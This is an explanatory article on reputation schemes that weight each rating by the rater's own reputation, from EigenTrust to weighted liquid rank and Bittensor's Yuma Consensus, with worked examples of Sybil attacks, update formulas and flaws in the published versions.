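# Reputation scores in which each rating is weighted by the rater's own reputation

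## What the schemes are and where they came from

A reputation system combines the ratings that members of an online community give one another into a score for each member, which helps strangers decide whether to deal with each other. eBay and Amazon run well-known examples. In one family of these systems, a rating counts for more when it comes from a member with a higher score.

A buyer needs a document translated and finds two sellers, both strangers to her. One is honest, and his eight ratings average four stars out of five. The other takes payment and delivers nothing, and two customers he cheated have given him one star each. The dishonest seller then opens ten accounts and gives himself five stars from each. His twelve ratings now average (2 × 1 + 10 × 5) / 12 = 4.33 stars, which puts him above the honest seller, though seven accounts would have been enough to do that.

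Accounts like these are cheap. Many sites ask a new member to type in a code from a text message, and vendors openly sell these confirmations to people who want accounts in bulk. Researchers at the University of Cambridge keep an index of the prices. The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) reported that the index averaged 12 US cents per confirmation for Amazon and 8 cents for Shopify. At the Amazon price, confirming the ten accounts would cost $1.20. When one party secretly controls many accounts, they are usually called Sybil accounts.

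Markets in which AI agents do the buying have the same problem with smaller sums. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied x402, a protocol that lets a program pay a website automatically. They counted 66 million payments from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers between March and August 2026. The median payment was one cent. Anyone can offer a service there under any description, and an outside inspection that costs a dollar isn't worth buying for a one-cent purchase. Voluntary feedback can also come from very few reviewers. On one of the blockchains (shared public ledgers) that *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 feedback records about AI agents.

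### Counting a rating by who gave it

The remedy is to multiply each rating by a rater weight, normally the rater's own reputation score. Put the stars on a scale from 0 to 1, so that one star is 0, four stars are 0.75 and five stars are 1. Suppose the two cheated customers have reputation scores of 0.8, and the ten new accounts have 0.05 each. The dishonest seller's weighted average is then

(10 × 0.05 × 1 + 2 × 0.8 × 0) / (10 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.8) = 0.24,

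or a little under two stars. To draw level with the honest seller he now needs 96 fake accounts, where the plain average required six. That is sixteen times as many, because 0.8 is sixteen times 0.05. At 12 cents apiece, though, 96 accounts still cost less than twelve dollars. Weighting by reputation multiplies the price of the fraud, and if the price was close to nothing to begin with, the factor has to be very large or the weight has to include something that costs more than an account.

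The result depends heavily on that 0.05. Every scheme must give some score to a participant with no history, and this default score (written R_d) is also the initial weight of a new account's ratings of others. If the two cheated customers are also newcomers, all twelve raters have the same weight and the dishonest seller's score returns to 4.33 stars.

A deeper problem is that the remedy is circular, because a rater's reputation also depends on ratings from other raters, whose reputations depend on ratings too. The owner of ten fake accounts can have them praise one another first and then the dishonest seller.

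Each score depends on other scores, but they can still be computed. One method is to give everyone a starting score, weight the ratings by those scores, compute new scores, and repeat until the scores stop changing. Another is to weight today's ratings by yesterday's scores. Neither method adds information that the ratings lack. For example, there might be two groups of ten accounts whose members give one another top marks and never deal with the other group. One group consists of satisfied customers, and the other belongs to a single swindler. The two patterns of ratings are identical, so no calculation on the ratings alone can show which group is which. A scheme has to use something else, such as a list of members known to be honest, money, or the age of the accounts. Much of the difference between schemes is in what they use for this.

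### Ratings as a network

*Extending Liquid Rank Toward Multi-Source Reputation Aggregation* (Znidar and Kolonin, 2026) calls the account that gives a rating the rater and the account that receives it the ratee. One account can be both. An explicit rating is an opinion that the rater states as a number or a vote, such as stars or a thumbs-down. An implicit rating is a judgement that the scheme infers from behaviour, most often from the amount a buyer paid. Anyone can invent a star rating without spending money. A payment doesn't show that the buyer was satisfied, because a cheated customer has also paid. A stake is money that a participant commits in support of an endorsement.

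The ratings form a network in which each participant is a point and each rating is an arrow from rater to ratee, labeled with numbers. If a buyer pays a translator $40 and gives four stars, the arrow from buyer to translator carries the numbers 0.75 and 40. Mathematicians call these numbers weights and the network a weighted directed graph.

How much weighting by the rater's reputation can do depends on who rates whom. Where participants both buy and sell, as companies trading software with one another might, reputation can pass from one participant to the next. In an ordinary consumer marketplace, buyers rate sellers but nobody rates buyers, so the scheme cannot learn which buyers to believe. Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2019), in *A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces*, took nine buyers to every seller, with no overlap, as the typical case, and conceded that there are then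 no rater reputations to weight by. This led the same team to look for other signs of a buyer's reliability, such as time and money spent on the market.

### From web pages to a market for AI services

The mathematician Edmund Landau proposed a version of the underlying calculation in 1895 for finding the winner of a chess tournament. It became famous through PageRank, which Sergey Brin and Larry Page published in 1998 and used as the basis for Google's search engine. PageRank treats a link from one web page to another as a vote of support. Each page's score is divided equally among the pages it links to, so a link from a page with a high score and few links is worth the most. The method has no way to record disapproval. It also favours old pages, because hardly any links point to a new page at first, however good it is.

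In 2003 *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, applied the idea to file sharing. Users of networks such as Gnutella downloaded files directly from one another's computers under opaque names, and malicious users answered almost any search with fake files. eBay already let buyers and sellers rate each other and summed the ratings from the last six months, but it used a central system to store and add them, and it counted all raters equally. EigenTrust needs no central system and gives some raters more weight than others. Each user's software subtracts the number of bad downloads it has had from another user from the number of good ones. A user's overall score combines these balances, each weighted by the overall score of the user reporting it. The designers name a few users in advance as trustworthy, such as the people who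 built the network, to give the calculation a starting point and to keep cheats who vouch only for one another from trapping it.

EigenTrust assumes that people who supply honest files will probably also report honestly on others, which Kamvar and colleagues call transitive trust. This seems reasonable for cheats who work alone, but organised cheats can exploit it. Kamvar and colleagues tested a case in which one group of accounts serves only good files and uses the reputation it earns to praise a second group that serves only bad ones. Another weakness is that EigenTrust sets negative balances to zero, so a user who has cheated someone ten times has the same score in that person's record as a stranger.

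Weighted liquid rank followed in *A Reputation System for Artificial Societies* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2018), which built on an earlier design for SingularityNET, a decentralised marketplace for AI services. The word "liquid" alludes to liquid democracy, in which people can hand their votes to someone they trust, who can hand them on. A 2017 post, *Proof of Reputation as Liquid Democracy for Blockchain*, had already made the comparison. Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2022), in *A Liquid Democracy System for Human-Computer Societies*, name PageRank as the starting point for the calculation.

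The 2018 design added money to the weights. A customer's vote on a service can count in proportion to the price of that service, and an endorsement in proportion to the stake behind it. In the translation example, suppose the two cheated customers paid $50 each. With their scores still at 0.8 and the fake accounts' scores at 0.05, the dishonest seller now needs $4,800 of fake purchases to draw level at 0.75, however many accounts he spreads them over. That is far more than the earlier $12, but he is paying himself. If the marketplace keeps a commission of 10%, the fraud costs him $480, but on a network that charges only a small transaction fee, he gets nearly all the money back. Ramji and colleagues make this point about x402, where money that moves between one party's own addresses stays under that party's control. The protection from weighting by money therefore depends heavily on what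 it costs to pay oneself, which is set by the market rather than the formula.

Weighted liquid rank also accounts for time, whereas PageRank computes its scores from the links that exist at one moment. It updates scores in steps, commonly of a day, by computing a result from the latest ratings alone and blending it with the old score. Recent conduct therefore counts for more than older conduct, and the score of an inactive account drifts towards a preset value. Weighted liquid rank also allows negative ratings, which PageRank lacks and EigenTrust discards.

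One such scheme is intended both to make shopping safer and to determine who governs blockchains and, eventually, whole communities of people and AI systems. The choice would be based on reputation instead of computing power or money.

### Security and equity

Schemes for marketplaces have more modest aims. *A Reputation System for Marketplaces* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2019) sets two goals, "security" and "equity", and gives priority to security. Security means finding participants who inflate their reputations with worthless fake services, so that buyers can avoid them. Equity means that an honest seller's score reflects the quality of what he sells, and that the scheme recognises newcomers and does not suppress them.

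These goals conflict. *A Reputation System for Market Security and Equity* (Kolonin, Duong and colleagues, 2022) describes the extreme case, in which a market could be entirely safe if it admitted only a few trusted sellers in each category, but no new or poor seller would ever get in. Loosening the rules so that beginners can recover from bad early reviews gives scammers the same chance, because a scammer with some fake praise and some genuine complaints can look much like a beginner still learning the trade.

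In the simulations of the 2019 marketplace paper, honest buyers who used the reputation system considered only sellers with a score of at least 0.4. If the default score for newcomers is 0.5, these buyers will consider a new honest seller from the first day, but also a cheat who has abandoned a ruined account and opened a new one. If the default is 0.1, they will consider neither. No default can separate the two sellers on the first day, because neither account has a record yet.

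EigenTrust starts new users at a score of zero so that cheats gain nothing by changing names. To let honest beginners prove themselves, it gives each download a 10% chance of coming from a user with a score of zero. Kamvar and colleagues chose 10% based on their simulations, and they give no reason to think it would suit a market where a bad purchase does far more harm than a broken file.

How buyers use the scores matters as much as the scores do. In one of the EigenTrust simulations, all twenty users were honest, and everyone downloaded from the available source with the highest score. In each run, a different user gained an early lead, which brought it more downloads and therefore more reputation, until it was heading toward supplying nearly every file it could. Kolonin and colleagues suspect the same loop in web search, where people link to the pages they find at the top of the results.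 Their 2022 paper therefore uses "equity" to mean both that scores are accurate and that each seller's share of the trade is proportional to the quality of its goods. By that standard, a market with accurate scores can still be inequitable if every buyer goes to the top-rated seller.

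## How a score is updated from one period to the next

*A Reputation System for Marketplaces*, by Kolonin and colleagues, gives the most detailed description of the update in weighted liquid rank. It covers the 2019 version. The 2018 and 2026 versions have the same outline but combine the ratings differently, and each has its own rule for old scores or inactive accounts.

### One period in order

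In the formulas, i is a ratee, j is a rater and t is the current period, so R_j(t−1) is the rater's score at the end of the previous period. F_ij is the rating that j gave i, between 0 and 1, and Q_ij is the amount of money involved, such as the purchase price. D_i is the ratee's raw update for the period, and P_i is that update normalised to the range from 0 to 1.

1. Fetch the scores from the end of the previous period. A rater who has none yet gets the default score R_d.
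2. Collect the period's ratings. Where a buyer left no rating, fill in a preset one. As an option, average all the ratings between the same two accounts, so that a buyer who rates one seller ten times in a day counts once.
3. Multiply each rating by the rater's score and by the money: F_ij × Q_ij × R_j(t−1).
4. Combine these products for each ratee into D_i.
5. Normalise D_i to get P_i.
6. Blend P_i with the ratee's old score. The conservatism C is the share of the old score that survives.
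7. Rescale the blended scores to the range from 0 to 1 and store them for the next period.

Step 3 uses scores that already exist, so one pass through the ratings is enough, but the weights are out of date. If ten customers expose an account as fraudulent in the morning, its ratings of other sellers still have yesterday's weight for the rest of the day.

The method also needs little memory. *Generalized Reputation Computation Ontology and Temporal Graph Architecture* (Kolonin, 2019) describes an implementation that holds only the current ratings, the old scores and the new scores at any one time. Anything earlier affects the result only through the old scores.

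### An average or a total

For step 4, Kolonin and colleagues used a weighted average in their 2018 design:

D_i = Σ_j (F_ij × Q_ij × R_j(t−1)) / Σ_j (Q_ij × R_j(t−1))

In this ratio form, Σ_j means a sum over everyone who rated i. The full 2018 design computes one such average for endorsements and another for transactions, then combines the two in preset proportions. It can also keep separate scores for aspects of a service, such as timeliness, or for fields of work, such as painting and pizza delivery.

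The 2019 version is the sum form, which keeps only the top line:

D_i = Σ_j (F_ij × Q_ij × R_j(t−1))

The result can be any size, so it is meaningful only once step 5 compares it with other sellers' totals. The simplest way to compare them is to divide each by the largest total in the market. Kolonin and colleagues present the 2019 version as a simplification and don't discuss why they dropped the denominator. Znidar and Kolonin returned to the ratio form in 2026.

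Suppose a seller has three customers in one day.

| Rater's score | Paid | Rating | Weight (score × paid) | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $40 | 0.75 | 36 | 27 |
| 0.5 (a newcomer) | $20 | 1.0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | $100 | 0.0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | | 56 | 37 |

The ratio form gives 37/56 = 0.66. If the highest total in the market that day is 74, the sum form gives 37/74 = 0.5. The next table compares these with two simpler averages and shows each blended with an old score of 0.6 at C = 0.5, before the final rescaling.

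| Method | Period update | Blended score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean of the ratings | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Mean weighted by payment only | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Ratio form | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Sum form | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The customer who paid $100 and complained dominates the mean weighted by payment alone. In the ratio form, his own low score reduces his weight to that of a newcomer who paid $20, so the result is more than twice as high. This is an improvement only if he was lying, and his low score is the only evidence of that in the formula.

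The ratio form has a serious weakness when a seller has few raters, because a rater's weight matters only relative to the seller's other raters. If the only rating is a 1.0 from an account with a score of 0.01 that paid $1, the 0.01 appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out, so the update is 1.0. A cheat who has no real customers therefore needs only one fake account, however poor its reputation. In the sum form, the same rating contributes only 0.01, compared with 74 for the leading seller, so the update is about 0.0001.

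The sum form gets this protection by rewarding sales volume. Suppose two sellers have customers who all have scores of 0.9 and all pay $40. One seller has a single customer, who gives him 1.0, for a total of 36. The other has twenty customers, who each give him 0.25, for a total of 180. If 180 is the highest total in the market, the highly rated seller's update is 0.2 and the poorly rated seller's is 1.0. The ratio form would give them 1.0 and 0.25, respectively.

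Complaints also affect totals and ratios differently. A rating of zero adds nothing to a total, so the seller in the first table has a total of 37 with or without the $100 complaint. In the ratio form, the complaint lowers his update from 0.80 to 0.66. An optional setting in the 2019 version, called downrating, lets complaints lower a total by turning ratings below 0.25 into negative numbers. It also shifts the higher ratings down, which reduces the seller's total from 37 to 34 before the complaint is counted. The complaint then reduces it to 24.

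Finally, in the sum form a seller's score depends on how well the market leader is doing. Suppose the leader has an exceptional day and reaches 222 instead of 74. The seller's update is then 0.17 instead of 0.5, and his blended score is 0.38 instead of 0.55. In the simulations where honest buyers ignored anyone below 0.4, they would now ignore him, though his own customers rated him exactly as before.

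### Normalising against the rest of the market

Dividing by the largest total leaves the gaps between sellers in proportion. The 2019 version also offers full-range normalisation, which subtracts the smallest total first:

P_i = (D_i − smallest D) / (largest D − smallest D)

Full-range normalisation gives the seller with the lowest total a zero, even if every seller is excellent. It turns totals of 100, 90 and 80 into 1, 0.5 and 0, whereas dividing each by the highest total gives 1, 0.9 and 0.8. If the seller with 80 had an old score of 0.6, his blended score at C = 0.5, which weights old and new scores equally, is 0.3 under full-range normalisation and 0.7 under plain division. Full-range normalisation is useful when the lowest seller is a cheat, because it widens the gap between his score and those of honest sellers. Simulations by Kolonin and colleagues gave conflicting results on whether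 the setting matters at all.

The formula also fails if every rated seller has the same total, or if only one seller was rated, because it then divides zero by zero. Kolonin and colleagues give no rule for this case.

Aluko and Kolonin (2021), in *Proof-of-Reputation*, adapted the method to a blockchain and changed the normalisation so that nobody falls to zero. They normalise the ratings themselves, before weighting them, and add 1 to both the numerator and the denominator, which also prevents division by zero. However, their ratings run from 0 to 1, so the largest and smallest differ by at most 1, and adding 1 is a large correction. The lowest normalised rating is at least (0 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.5, so the worst possible opinion of a participant counts for at least half as much as the best.

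When Kolonin and colleagues tried the 2018 design on real communities, a few members had very high scores and almost everyone else was at zero. This problem led to the replacement of D_i with log10(1 + D_i), which narrows such gaps. If the leader has a total of 10,000 and another member has 10, plain division gives the other member a score of 0.001, while the logarithmic version gives 0.26.

Znidar and Kolonin's 2026 version finds the largest update separately within each type of account, so currency exchanges, for instance, are compared only with other exchanges. This keeps a busy type of account from pushing down the scores of a quiet one, but it lets accounts of different types reach the maximum with very different amounts of activity. Someone also has to decide which type each account belongs to, and an account in a type with little competition can reach the maximum more easily.

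After blending, the 2019 version rescales all the scores again. Kolonin and colleagues refer readers to their program code for the exact method. If each score is divided by the highest one, and the highest blended score in the market is 0.9, the score of the seller in the worked example rises from 0.55 to 0.61. His stored score is then higher than his old score of 0.6, although his update for the day was only 0.5.

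### Blending the new with the old

In the 2018 design, the old score and the update count in proportion to the time each one covers. With daily updates, the score on day n is

R_i(n) = ((n − 1) × R_i(n−1) + P_i) / n

On day 1 the old score is multiplied by zero, so a participant's default score vanishes from his own record at the first update. It still matters that day as the weight of his ratings of others. From then on, his score is the plain average of all his daily updates. (This assumes that the count begins when the account does. If it begins when the market opens, someone who joins on day 100 has a score that is 99% default.)

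A running average reacts very slowly once it covers many periods. If a seller has 99 perfect days and cheats everyone on day 100, his score falls from 1.00 to 0.99. This is hard to reconcile with Kolonin and colleagues' principle, in *A Liquid Democracy System for Human-Computer Societies*, that recent ratings should count for more than old ones. The 2018 design does allow extra factors that make old scores fade faster, but it doesn't specify how large they should be.

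The 2019 version fixes the proportions instead:

R_i(t) = C × R_i(t−1) + (1 − C) × P_i

The influence of each update now shrinks by the factor C in every later period. At C = 0.5, today's update makes up 50% of the score, yesterday's 25% and the day before's 12.5%. The score of the seller who cheats after 99 perfect days falls to 0.5 at once. The default score fades in the same way. After ten periods it accounts for 0.1% of the score at C = 0.5, but still 35% at C = 0.9. Fixed proportions are also common in other reputation schemes. *MiniRep* (2026), a study of how to combine the answers of AI agents that debate one another, includes a comparison method that gives new feedback a fixed share of 0.15, equivalent to C = 0.85.

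Programmers should take this formula from the 2019 text and not from the pseudocode that Kolonin and colleagues published for the same algorithm. In *A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces*, Kolonin and colleagues print the blending step as

old_ranks × conservatism + N × (1 − differential_ranks)

and don't define N. The 1 − C has become 1 minus the period update, which reverses the effect of the ratings. Suppose N is 1, the old score is 0.6 and C is 0.5. A perfect update then gives a score of 0.3 and the worst possible update gives 1.3. This is surely a slip, but Kolonin and colleagues reprinted the line in their 2022 paper on market security and equity.

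Aluko and Kolonin make a similar error. Their constant α is the share of the new result, so the old score should be multiplied by 1 − α, but they print α − 1, which is negative. With their setting of α = 0.6, a participant would lose 0.4 points for every point of reputation already earned. The designers' implementation of the scheme is in SingularityNET's public repository *Reputation*, though the accompanying notes describe it as early pre-alpha and discourage production use.

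### Accounts that receive no ratings

In the 2019 version, a participant who receives no ratings in a period gets the decayed score R_c in place of an update:

R_i(t) = C × R_i(t−1) + (1 − C) × R_c

Kolonin and colleagues usually set R_c to 0 and both C and the default score to 0.5. With these values, a seller at 0.8 falls to 0.4 after one idle day and to 0.2 after two, before the final rescaling. A new account would start at 0.5, so an honest seller who takes a day off does better by abandoning his old account and opening another. Reputation systems are meant to discourage cheats from doing this. A day without customers also lowers his score as much as a day on which every customer gives him zero, because the sum form makes both updates 0.

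The final rescaling can undo some of this. If nobody trades for a day, every score halves, but dividing them all by the highest score then brings them back up in proportion. Being idle hurts the seller only when others are trading.

In the 2026 version, Znidar and Kolonin have inactive accounts drift back to the default score instead. This removes the honest seller's reason to start again, because waiting never takes him below a newcomer's score. But a bad score now also rises while the account is idle. With the values from their own example, C = 0.8 and a default of 0.5, a cheat at 0.1 climbs above 0.4 after seven idle periods. This probably matters little where new accounts are easy to open, since he could have had 0.5 immediately under a new name. It matters more in a market that prevents this by checking identities.

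Both rules change a participant's score when there is no new evidence about him. An alternative is to keep the score and lower the confidence in it. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain, stores two numbers for each agent, one for favourable evidence and one for unfavourable. The expected reputation is the favourable share of the total, so an agent with 9 and 3 has a reputation of 0.75. While the agent is inactive, both numbers shrink by the same factor, perhaps to 4.5 and 1.5. Its reputation stays at 0.75, but new evidence can change it more easily. Weighted liquid rank stores a single number, so it cannot distinguish a seller with an average record from one with no record.

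The fallback value can also vary. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which simulates a labour market for AI agents, also discounts old evidence, but it uses the recent average performance on each kind of task as the base rate. An agent with little history therefore starts from the recent average for that kind of work.

### Adding scores from outside

Znidar and Kolonin's version can also include reputations from other systems. It computes a core score from the market's own ratings, then takes a weighted average of that score and the outside scores. The result determines how much the participant's ratings count in the next period. In their example, the core score has a weight of 0.8 and a single outside score has a weight of 0.2, and both scores start at 0.5. If the outside score jumps to 1.0, for instance because the participant has passed an identity check, the combined score rises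 at once to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.6.

Conservatism slows changes in the core but not this jump. In a second example, the participant also receives small positive ratings in every period and one unusually good rating in period 30. The effect of that rating fades over about 15 periods, which fits C = 0.8, since 0.8 to the power of 15 is about 0.035. Nothing slows changes in an outside score in this way unless the system that produces it does. If that system is easier to cheat, an attacker can raise their score there and gain voting weight in the market.

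### How often to update

Kolonin and colleagues consider several update schedules in the 2018 design. A program can recalculate everything from the first rating onwards, which is slow but lets it correct scores when someone later withdraws or changes a rating. It can update after every transaction, which avoids delays but is difficult when many computers share the work. Updating at fixed intervals, such as days or months, takes less computation, but scores become out of date towards the end of each interval. For blockchains, they suggest updating after each block of transactions.

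The effect of C also depends on the update interval. At C = 0.5, a week-old score has a weight of 50% if updates are weekly, but less than 1% if they are daily. Weekly updates would need C = 0.008 to reduce the weight of old scores as quickly as daily ones. Kolonin and colleagues compared daily and weekly updates without changing the other settings, so their results cannot separate the effect of updating more often from the effect of discounting old scores faster.

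The length of the update period matters most for sellers with few customers. Suppose a seller makes one sale a week and always earns a perfect update of 1.0. With daily updates, C = 0.5 and R_c = 0, his score rises to about 0.50 on the day of the sale and falls to 0.01 before the next one. With weekly updates and the same sales, his score approaches 1.0.

A longer interval gives a seller who turns dishonest more time to use his old score, but publishing every rating immediately isn't always best. In *How Often Should Reputation Mechanisms Update a Trader's Reputation Profile?* (2006), Dellarocas analysed markets where sellers choose whether to behave well and ratings are sometimes mistaken. He found that publishing a summary after every k transactions can produce more cooperation than publishing each rating immediately, provided that honest selling is profitable enough. He also derived formulas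 for the best k. His result concerns how often buyers see new information, and his model has no rater weights, so it doesn't give the right interval for weighted liquid rank.

### Who does the calculation

The simplest arrangement is a single agency that everyone trusts. The 2018 design also allows several agencies, or all members of the community, to take part. Agencies that work independently may publish different scores for the same seller, so they have to agree if they want one official score.

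For the second arrangement, Kolonin and colleagues propose that each agency submit its complete list of scores. The lists should be identical, and the first mismatch triggers a warning to the administrators. Once enough identical lists have arrived, their scores become official. If too many lists differ, the most common one is used, provided the required minimum number of agencies submitted it, and the administrators receive the names of the agencies whose lists differed from it. If no list reaches that minimum in time, the old scores stay in use while someone investigates.

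Exact agreement is a strict requirement, particularly with the sum form. If one agency misses a rating of the market leader, the largest total changes and so does every other seller's update. The agencies must therefore agree on the list of ratings before they can agree on the scores. Agreement also doesn't prove that each agency did the work, because the proposal doesn't stop an agency from copying a list that another has already submitted. Members would be especially tempted to do this under the variant that pays them for submitting the accepted scores.

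In Aluko and Kolonin's scheme, the participants with the highest reputations update the scores. The scheme selects a group of them that together holds more than half of all the reputation in the network, and picks one member at random as leader. The leader computes the new scores and the others check them. The scores take effect when members with more than two-thirds of the group's reputation approve, and anyone in the network can then read them. Aluko and Kolonin acknowledge that the system is most vulnerable at the start, when everyone has the same default score. A group that gains enough reputation in that phase could later approve its own scores.

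## What counts as a rating: opinions, payments and stakes

The update formulas take each rating and each sum of money as given. In their liquid democracy paper, Kolonin and colleagues list four sources for these numbers: money that members stake on one another, explicit ratings of transactions, payments between members, and reviews or mentions in text, audio or video. These sources can give conflicting results for the same seller, as when a dishonest seller with many customers takes in a lot of money but gets angry reviews.

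Kolonin and colleagues also want ratings from humans to take unconditional precedence over ratings from AI systems. Their formulas have no term for this, and applying the rule would require knowing which accounts belong to humans.

### Stars, and buyers who leave none

In the 2019 marketplace paper, Kolonin and colleagues use a five-step scale for explicit ratings: unsatisfactory (0), satisfactory (0.25), good (0.5), very good (0.75) and excellent (1). Four of the five labels are favourable, so a buyer who picks the middle step to mean "so-so" has rated the service "good".

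If the scheme ignores money, the sum form multiplies each rating, F_ij, by the rater's previous reputation, R_j(t−1), and adds up the results. Four customers who each give 0.25 then contribute as much as one equally reputable customer who gives 1.0. In the team's simulations, this version never protected buyers.

When a buyer leaves no rating, the 2019 version fills in a default rating, written F_d. Suppose ten buyers with equal reputations each pay a seller $40. One rates him 1.0, one rates him 0.0 and the other eight leave no rating. In the ratio form, his update is 0.9 if F_d is 1, 0.5 if F_d is 0.5, and 0.1 if F_d is 0, so the default matters far more than the two real opinions. In the sum form with F_d at 0.5, four-fifths of his total comes from buyers who expressed no view, so a scheme meant to use opinions is mostly counting payments. A seller who cheats benefits from this whenever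 his victims don't complain.

In the ratio form, leaving out unrated purchases avoids having to guess a rating for them. In the sum form, it has the same effect as setting F_d to 0, so a seller whose customers seldom leave ratings ranks below one whose customers often do. Kolonin and colleagues didn't compare different values of F_d, and their simulated buyers rated their purchases, so the simulations can't be used to choose a value.

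### Payments, alone and with an opinion

A scheme can also ignore opinions and add up Q_ij × R_j(t−1) over all buyers, where each buyer's payment to the seller is multiplied by that buyer's reputation. This works only in the sum form, because in the ratio form the numerator and denominator would be identical and every seller would score 1.

A first payment shows only that the buyer expected to be satisfied, but a fifth payment to the same seller is much better evidence because the buyer has seen the first four results. Payments alone can therefore be some evidence of honesty in the 2019 simulations, where an honest buyer never returned to a seller who had cheated him. They are much weaker evidence in trades where most people buy once, such as wedding photography. Payments also reflect price, so one $1,000 commission counts as much as 25 jobs at $40, however well either seller did the work.

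Multiplying the explicit rating by the payment, F_ij × Q_ij × R_j(t−1), makes the score depend on the rater's opinion again, but it lets a seller cheat customers who pay little and still score well. Suppose he serves ten customers honestly at $100 each and cheats fifty customers at $2 each. If all sixty have equal reputations and rate him truthfully, his update in the ratio form is 1,000/1,100 = 0.91, although he cheated five customers out of six. A buyer about to spend $2 needs a different score from one about to spend $100, but the formula gives both the same score.

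### Comments read for sentiment

Written comments are the least developed input. In their 2018 design, Kolonin and colleagues treat a comment as an implicit rating to be inferred from the text, but they don't specify how. In his later paper on the data structure, Kolonin suggests recording which words in a post are positive or negative. Word lists make obvious mistakes. "No problems at all" contains a negative word, and an angry reply to a news post may be about the news rather than the person who posted it.

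Kolonin and colleagues computed reputations on Steemit, a blogging network that keeps its posts and votes on a blockchain, and assumed that every comment was positive. Fifty people warning others about a scam would therefore raise the scammer's score. The team judged the results plausible for the members whose histories they inspected, but they were measuring something closer to attention than approval.

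### Endorsements and the money behind them

An endorsement is a standing opinion about a participant, not tied to any one purchase. In the 2018 design, one member grants an endorsement to another, can revoke it later, and may back it with a financial stake. Endorsements range from −1 to 1. In the ratio form, the endorsement replaces the rating and the stake replaces the payment.

The stake multiplies the endorsement in every period until the endorser withdraws it. A $100 purchase enters one update and its effect then fades, whereas a $100 stake posted in January still counts in full in June, even if the endorser hasn't looked at the service since. Znidar and Kolonin cite following an account as an example of an endorsement, though people also follow accounts they distrust.

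The ratio form's weakness with few raters is worse for endorsements. If every endorser gives a seller a 1, the result is 1, whether they staked one dollar or a million. The amounts matter only when endorsers disagree, for example when someone stakes money on a negative endorsement. The 2018 design then averages this result with the result from transactions. If the two results have equal weight, a seller whose customers rate him 0.2 on average could reach 0.6 before normalisation by endorsing himself from a second account with a stake of one dollar. The sum form would make the amounts count, but the 2019 version leaves endorsements out, and the 2026 version has the same problem as the 2018 design.

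In the 2018 paper, Kolonin and colleagues don't mention forfeiture or say who holds the money, how long the endorser must commit it, or whether the same sum can back several endorsements at once. Znidar and Kolonin don't settle these questions either. In the design as published, a stake is money that the endorser shows and presumably gets back.

At an interest rate of 5% a year, committing $1,000 for 30 days just to show it costs about $4, whether the endorser is honest or a swindler. Now suppose that endorsers lose the stake if the market decides that the seller is a cheat, and that this happens to 20% of the endorsements of real cheats and, by mistake, to 1% of the endorsements of honest sellers. The expected loss is then $200 for the swindler and $10 for the honest endorser. Because false endorsements cost more on average when the stake can be lost, a buyer who sees such a stake learns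 something about whether the endorsement is true, whereas a stake that is only shown is evidence only that the endorser has $1,000.

Polkadot, a blockchain network whose validators stake money for the right to confirm transactions, has stricter rules. *Offenses and Slashes* lists penalties of up to 100% of the stake for the most serious misconduct, such as mass collusion. For equivocation, which means signing contradictory statements, each offender loses a share of min((3x/n)², 1), where x is the number of offenders and n is the number of active validators. With 300 validators, a single offender loses 0.01%, thirty offenders lose 9% each, and a hundred lose everything. The share rises with the number of offenders because many offending at once look like a conspiracy, whereas a lone offender may just have a badly configured machine.

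Two contradictory signatures are enough to prove equivocation, but there is no similar proof that a translation was bad. A marketplace would therefore need arbitrators, and honest endorsers would bear the risk of the arbitrators' mistakes. Endorsers would probably be most reluctant to endorse newcomers, whom they know least about, but Kolonin and colleagues hoped in 2019 that staking would make the market fairer to newcomers in particular.

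The simulation of staking in weighted liquid rank was left to future work, and nobody seems to have published one since. The simulations in the liquid democracy paper cover payments and two measures of a buyer's activity. Znidar and Kolonin's two numerical examples involve no stakes, and they write that the model still needs simulations to test its stability and resistance to manipulation. The nearest work concerns a different scheme, a market whose members stake credit points, which Wen, Huang and Xiao (2023) proposed in *An Intrinsic Integrity-Driven Rating Model for a Sustainable Reputation System*. HackerNoon's *Monte Carlo Simulations for a Sustainable Blockchain Driven Reputation System*, apparently a reprint of part of that paper, covers simulations of how members divide their stakes between their own actions and their ratings. That model's rules differ from those of weighted liquid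 rank, so its results don't carry over.

### Stake as the rater's weight in Bittensor

More practical experience with stakes comes from Bittensor, a network that pays people in its own currency, TAO, for providing AI services. The network consists of separate markets called subnets, each for one kind of task, such as generating images or predicting how proteins fold. In *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, Maymin (2026), who co-owns a project on the network, counted 128 subnets in March 2026, each with up to 256 participants. Miners do the work and validators score it. Miners receive 41% of each subnet's new currency, validators 41% and the subnet's owner 18%. The new currency across the network was worth about $1.2 million a day.

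Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* sets out how the network combines the scores. Each validator divides a total of 1 among the miners. If F_ij is the share that validator j gives miner i, and s_j is the validator's share of all the stake, then the miner's rank is

Σ_j s_j × min(F_ij, M_i)

The cap M_i is the highest score for which validators holding at least half of the stake gave the miner that score or higher. A miner's pay is proportional to the miner's rank. The stake s_j replaces both the rater's reputation and the payment used in weighted liquid rank.

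Suppose three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and give a miner 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Validators with 60% of the stake gave at least 0.3, but only 25% of the stake is behind 0.9, so the cap is 0.3. This lowers the miner's rank from 0.41 to 0.26. If the validator who gave 0.9 held 60% of the stake and the others 20% each, the cap would be 0.9 and the rank 0.64. The cap therefore limits validators who favour their own miners only when they hold a minority of the stake.

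A Bittensor validator that gives a miner excessive scores loses part of its "bond" with that miner, a running record that determines the validator's own pay. The newest result typically makes up 10% of this record, which corresponds to a conservatism of 0.9. Bittensor's developers call the penalty slashing, but the formulas reduce only the validator's earnings, not its stake.

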